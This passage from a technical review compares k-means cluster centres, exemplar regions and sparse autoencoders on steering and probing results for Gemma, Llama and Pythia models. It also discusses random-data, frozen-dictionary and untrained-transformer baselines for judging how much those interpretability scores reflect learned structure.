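Moving an activation $x$ part of the way towards a cluster centre $c$, to $x + \alpha(c - x)$, is a milder form of the centroid patch in Qwen. The SAE method instead adds a multiple of a latent's direction, giving $x + \alpha d$. This adds the same vector to every activation, while the step towards a centre depends on the starting point. Moving two activations towards the same centre also brings them closer together, because it multiplies their difference by $1 - \alpha$.

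Suppose the first coordinate is large in all activations, the second represents the concept we want to change, and the third carries other information. The activation is $(10, 3, 4)$, the k-means centre is $(10, -3, 0)$, and the SAE direction is $(0, -1, 0)$.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Move halfway to the centre | (10, 0, 2) |
| Add 3 times the SAE direction | (10, 0, 4) |
| Add half the centre | (15, 1.5, 4) |

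Moving an activation towards the K-means cluster centre changes the concept as much as adding the SAE direction does, but it also removes half of the other information in the activation. Adding the centre to the activation instead works poorly because it mostly increases the coordinate that all activations share.

Shafran and colleagues tested each intervention with both methods on 100 latents or regions at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o mini rated the text for how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two:

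| | Move towards it | Add it |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centre, N = 32,000 | 0.240 | 0.124 |
| SAE direction | 0.177 | 0.195 |

Steering clearly worked better when activations were moved towards a centre than when the centre was added to them. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that a centre represents a location rather than a direction. But adding the whole centre is an unfair test of it as a direction, because the centre includes a component that all activations share. Subtracting the overall mean from the centre first would be closer to how DiffMean produces a steering direction.

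Shafran and colleagues describe the loss from moving towards an SAE direction as sharp, but it was only 0.018. With standard deviations of about 0.2 over 100 latents, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The intervention is also hard to interpret, because an SAE direction has no natural length and so doesn't define a point to move to.

The main comparison used the better intervention for each method and tested 250 latents or regions in each of two layers per model. The median score for MFA centres was roughly double the SAE's in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except in layer 8. Increasing $N$ from 1,000 to 32,000 did not consistently improve the scores. The test did not use the MFA's local directions, so the result probably applies fairly well to k-means centroids too.

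The centres did better because the text expressed the concept more strongly, though it was usually slightly less fluent. At layer 18 of Gemma, average fluency was 0.855 for centres with $N$ = 32,000 and 1.004 for SAE directions. We would expect this if moving towards a centre erases other information in the activation.

The setup hides most of that loss, because every test started from the same three words, "I think that", which leave little information to preserve. At the end of the prompt, $x$ was also always the same, so $\alpha(\mu - x)$ was a fixed vector there. The test therefore can't show whether centres steer well from different starting points. In Wu and colleagues' own steering test, the model has to answer an instruction, and part of the score depends on how well it does so, so centres might lose some of their lead there.

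The concept scores depend on the same kinds of descriptions as the interpretability fraction, so a latent with a wrong description gets a low score even when steering with it has a strong and consistent effect.

Good detectors don't necessarily make good steering directions. On Wu and colleagues' steering test at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the best latents for detection scored 0.132, slightly less than the pre-paired latents at 0.151. The linear probe scored 0.091, despite its excellent detection score. We therefore can't infer from EP's AxBench result that its regions would steer well. Prompting the model scored 0.731 on the same test, and it also beat both centres and SAE directions in Shafran and colleagues' test.

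### When a region is enough

Knowing only which region an activation falls into can be enough if the property we care about largely determines the region and the task needs no other information about the activation. Steering from a nearly empty prompt meets both conditions. Detecting a concept with distinctive vocabulary probably does too, although EP's best detection scores come from directions rather than region labels. Regions predict the labels of whole texts moderately well, and using more regions improves the predictions.

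Changing one attribute while preserving the rest usually takes several numbers that can vary independently. Region centres can do it for a broad attribute such as a continent if the regions come from suitable prompts, but they fail on the answer position in multiple-choice questions. PCA and the full MFA both beat the SAE on that task in both models, so the independent numbers that a single centroid lacks don't have to come from an SAE's sparse sum.

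## Random baselines and what they do to the scores

Comparing k-means with an SAE shows which one scores higher, but a random baseline is needed to judge how much either score depends on what the language model has learned. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of clusters and 80% of SAE latents, but also 78% of the latents of an SAE with random weights. The SAE's score would then be almost worthless as evidence that its latents reflect what the model has learned, and the clusters would need their own random baseline before anyone could interpret their lead.

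*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience demonstration. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper describes a similar result in which a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews, with some success, from the activations of a BERT model with random weights. It recommends testing findings against null models. For clusters and SAEs, a null model can randomise the data, the dictionary or the language model.

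### K-means on random data

In a tentative run by Heimersheim, k-means explained 70% to 85% of the variance in random data, about the same as in Pythia-70M's activations. Heimersheim warned that the code was unchecked and does not seem to have posted a check since. If the result held for random data that resembled Pythia's activations only in scale and dimension, we could learn almost nothing about the model from the k-means scores.

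It cannot hold for the simplest random data, an isotropic Gaussian, which varies equally in every direction. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives the smallest error that any code of a given length can achieve. For Gaussian data with $D$ equally variable dimensions, a code of $R$ bits leaves at least $2^{-2R/D}$ of the variance unexplained. A label for one of 16,384 clusters carries 14 bits, and Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so

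$$\mathrm{VE} \leq 1 - 2^{-2 \times 14/512} \approx 0.037 .$$

K-means could explain at most about 4% of the variance of new random points. A geometric estimate is close to this. A random point in 512 dimensions is almost perpendicular to almost every centroid, and even the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.18 with it. Moving the right distance along that direction explains $0.18^2$, or about 3%, of the point's squared length. With only six training points per cluster, k-means would probably score below zero, because the noise in each centroid would add more error than the match in direction removes.

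Random data with fewer effective dimensions is much easier to cluster. If the variance along the principal components is $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the best code ignores the components below some level $\theta$ and reduces the error along each of the others to $\theta$. The ceiling is then

$$\mathrm{VE}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(\theta, \lambda_i)}{\sum_i \lambda_i}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \sum_{\lambda_i > \theta} \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{\lambda_i}{\theta} = \log_2 N .$$

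For $N$ = 16,384, this gives:

| Gaussian data | Most variance that k-means can explain |
|---|---|
| 512 dimensions, equal variance | 4% |
| 100 dimensions, equal variance | 18% |
| 512 dimensions, variance of the $i$-th proportional to $1/i$ | 39% |
| 20 dimensions, equal variance | 62% |
| 512 dimensions, 80% of the variance in one and the rest spread evenly | 80% |
| 10 dimensions, equal variance | 86% |

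Heimersheim's 70% to 85% would therefore be possible for Gaussian data with about 10 to 16 equally variable dimensions, or with one dominant direction.

Scoring k-means on the points it was fitted to would also raise the figure. If we divide $T$ random points into $N$ groups without looking at them, the group means explain about $N/T$ of the variance of those points and none of the variance of new ones. With 16,384 groups, that is 16% for 100,000 points and 70% for 23,000 points. K-means would explain more of their variance, since it chooses the groups to fit the points.

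A third possibility is that the mean was not subtracted, the same omission that inflated Heimersheim's first scores on Pythia. Random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, so the mean accounts for 75% of their average square. A single centroid would therefore score 75% on such data if the mean were not subtracted. Heimersheim did not say what kind of random data the run used, so we can't tell which of these explanations applies, if any does.

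A proper control would run k-means on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the activations, using the same numbers of clusters and training points and scoring new points with the same formula. If k-means did equally well on both, its score on the activations would reflect only how unevenly they vary across directions. A higher score on the activations would show structure beyond the covariance, though a few massive activations could also cause this, so the comparison should leave them out. Anyone with the covariance of Pythia's activations could also compute the ceiling without running k-means on random data, and check whether 75% or 87% exceeds it.

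### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the activations alone and randomised the dictionary. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, together with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent adds a random direction that never changes. The encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or more.
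- **Frozen encoder.** Random encoder directions determine what each latent responds to. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

These are the results for SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three random seeds. The SAEs are of a type called BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latent values in a whole batch of tokens:

| | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing (RAVEL) |
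|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The judge was given equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so guessing would score 0.5. About 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7 when the encoder was frozen.

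Neither baseline did well on both probing and editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but the probing score they cite (0.69, against 0.72 for the trained SAE) comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing score (0.73, against 0.72) comes from the soft-frozen one. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAE's lead was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used three seeds, so a lead that wasn't significant may still be real.

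The editing results at layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B are hard to interpret because even the trained SAEs barely worked. They scored 0.51 to 0.53, when leaving the activation unchanged would score about 0.5. The baselines scored about the same, at 0.48 to 0.52. At layer 12, where the trained SAE did work, the frozen decoder baseline lost most of that SAE's improvement over leaving the activation unchanged.

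Scores also depend on which half of the SAE a test uses. Probing and automated interpretability tests use only the encoder, so their scores stayed the same within noise when Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. Good probing scores with a frozen decoder are therefore less surprising than they sound, since the encoder was free to learn. Freezing the encoder is the harder test, and it lowered the five-latent probing score from 0.849 to 0.731.

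The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A latent that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that any latent can match a given feature's direction, but a latent can still have a high similarity with the feature. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity with a perpendicular direction to 0.31. Variance explained then fell to 0.691, but editing still scored 0.681 and probing with one latent 0.637. The editing score in particular seems to depend very little on learning in the decoder.

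K-means clusters can't fit noise nearly as well as these SAEs can. Specifying which 160 of 73,728 latents are active takes about 1,640 bits. In principle, that is enough to explain 63% of the variance of isotropic Gaussian data in 2,304 dimensions, even without the latents' values. A label for one of 73,728 clusters carries about 16 bits, enough to explain 1%. A frozen decoder that explains 57% of the variance in real activations may therefore get most of its score from the size of its code, whereas a high k-means score has to come from structure in the data, even if that structure is only an uneven covariance.

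### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built as sparse sums of features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. The SAEs had as many latents as there were features, and their L0 matched the number of features in each activation. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

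When all features were equally common, two SAE designs explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, they explained 71% of the variance, and one recovered 7% of the features and the other 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

The fourth design, the plain top-k SAE, recovered features much better, so the others did not fail simply because the data made recovery impossible. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, the top-k SAE's average best match with a true feature was 0.64 at an L0 of 20, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. But on Gemma's activations, its frozen versions were as competitive as those of the other designs.

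These results changed how Korznikov and colleagues described their work. The abstract of their February preprint reported that SAEs recover only 9% of true features and do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms. The later abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports the failure for three of four designs and concludes that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

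Nobody seems to have run k-means on this artificial data, but we can estimate its score. A label for one of 3,200 clusters carries 11.6 bits, so if the data is roughly Gaussian, k-means could explain about 15% of the variance. The SAEs would beat it by about 50 percentage points despite recovering only three features. A large lead in reconstruction can therefore show that activations are easier to describe as sums than as clusters, but not that the SAE has found the parts of those sums.

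### SAEs on untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model itself. They trained top-32 SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. One version was the model before any training. For another, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. For a third, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens.

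Another control kept the trained model but gave it a new random vector each time a token occurred, so occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

Llama-3.1-70B wrote explanations for 100 latents per SAE and then judged whether marked tokens fitted them, a method called fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest models, random versions scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Heap and colleagues published the scores as curves rather than exact figures. They also cite two cases in which SAE results differed between trained and random models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a clear gap in interpretability scores for one-layer transformers, and another group found much more meaningful structure in trained models of chess games than in random ones.

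Token identity is the likely explanation. A transformer with random weights still gives the word "small" a similar activation whenever it occurs, so an SAE can learn a latent for "small" and a judge can explain it easily. Latents for single words such as "small", "tasks" and "papers" appeared in the random models. The control removed this regularity and scored near chance, which fits the explanation.

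Latents from the trained and random models responded to different things, even where their average scores did not differ. In the random models, latents that responded to many different tokens generally had poor explanations. Only the trained models had latents of this kind with good explanations. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that an SAE has learned something from a trained model, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

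The share of loss that the SAE recovers when spliced into the random control model is meaningless, because that model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE.

### Which scores separate training from noise

No direct rebuttal of either study seems to have appeared, but later experiments show that some scores separate trained SAEs from random ones quite well. Chanin built an SAE in which both the encoder and the decoder were random, and set its threshold so that its L0 matched that of a trained Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. Unlike the frozen baselines, it had no trained part that could compensate. These are its scores at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, on a reduced version of SAEBench:

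| Test | Trained SAE | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| Probing, five latents, larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.291 |

All the gaps are far larger than the noise. However, Chanin warns that someone who saw only the random SAE's probing score might mistake the SAE for a weak but meaningful one. The random SAE's interpretability score of 0.694 is slightly below the 0.71 that a judge can get by always answering "no".

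Stability across seeds also distinguishes trained models from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on a GPT-2 with random weights. On the trained model, about 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs (stable) and about 10% in at most 5% of them (unstable). On the random model, the stable share fell sharply and unstable latents dominated, even though many latents still got high detection scores. With ten times as much SAE training, the unstable share on the trained model levelled off at about 8%.

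Labelled concepts can also help distinguish trained SAEs from random baselines. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents of SAEs for CLIP, a model of images and text, to concepts people labelled in images. The matching scores dropped sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations. On a different measure, CKNNA, the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones, so a new metric needs to be tested on such baselines before anyone relies on it.

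### Controls that clusters still lack

K-means seems to lack a comparable set of controls. Heimersheim's unchecked run is the only attempt at a random-data baseline, and nobody appears to have published a test of clusters from an untrained language model.

Exemplar partitioning (EP) has been evaluated with some of the same tests as the random SAEs, at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. On RAVEL, Chanin's random SAE scored 0.291, no worse than EP's 0.276 to 0.290. In single-region probing, EP scored 0.641 to 0.661, between the frozen encoder's 0.638 and the frozen decoder's 0.692. These two tests give no evidence that EP's regions are better than random latents. They don't show that the regions are as meaningless as random latents either, because the dictionaries differ greatly in size and L0.

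EP is also a partial control for k-means, because its exemplars never move. Region means did much better than exemplars on AxBench, so averaging over a region seems to matter considerably for detection. We don't know whether the careful placement of k-means centroids adds anything. To test this, we could pick $N$ activations at random, assign every other activation to the nearest one and take the mean of each group. This is a single round of k-means and corresponds to a frozen encoder with a trained decoder. If the resulting clusters scored as well as fully fitted ones, most of the score would come from simply dividing the space rather than from finding natural groups.

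For interpretability, the most useful control would be to run k-means on activations from a transformer with random weights and repeat the decoy test. The clusters would probably follow single tokens, as the SAE latents did, which would make the real sets easy to pick. If accuracy stayed near the 97% that Qwen's clusters reached, the test would be measuring how consistently clusters group the same words, which is possible even with an untrained model. Repeating k-means on the same activations would also test stability. In isotropic noise, rotating a good set of centroids gives another that is just as good, so separate runs should disagree. Clusters around common words should recur in every run, even in the untrained model. Recurring clusters would therefore show that the activations have structure, but only a comparison with the trained model could show that any of it was learned.
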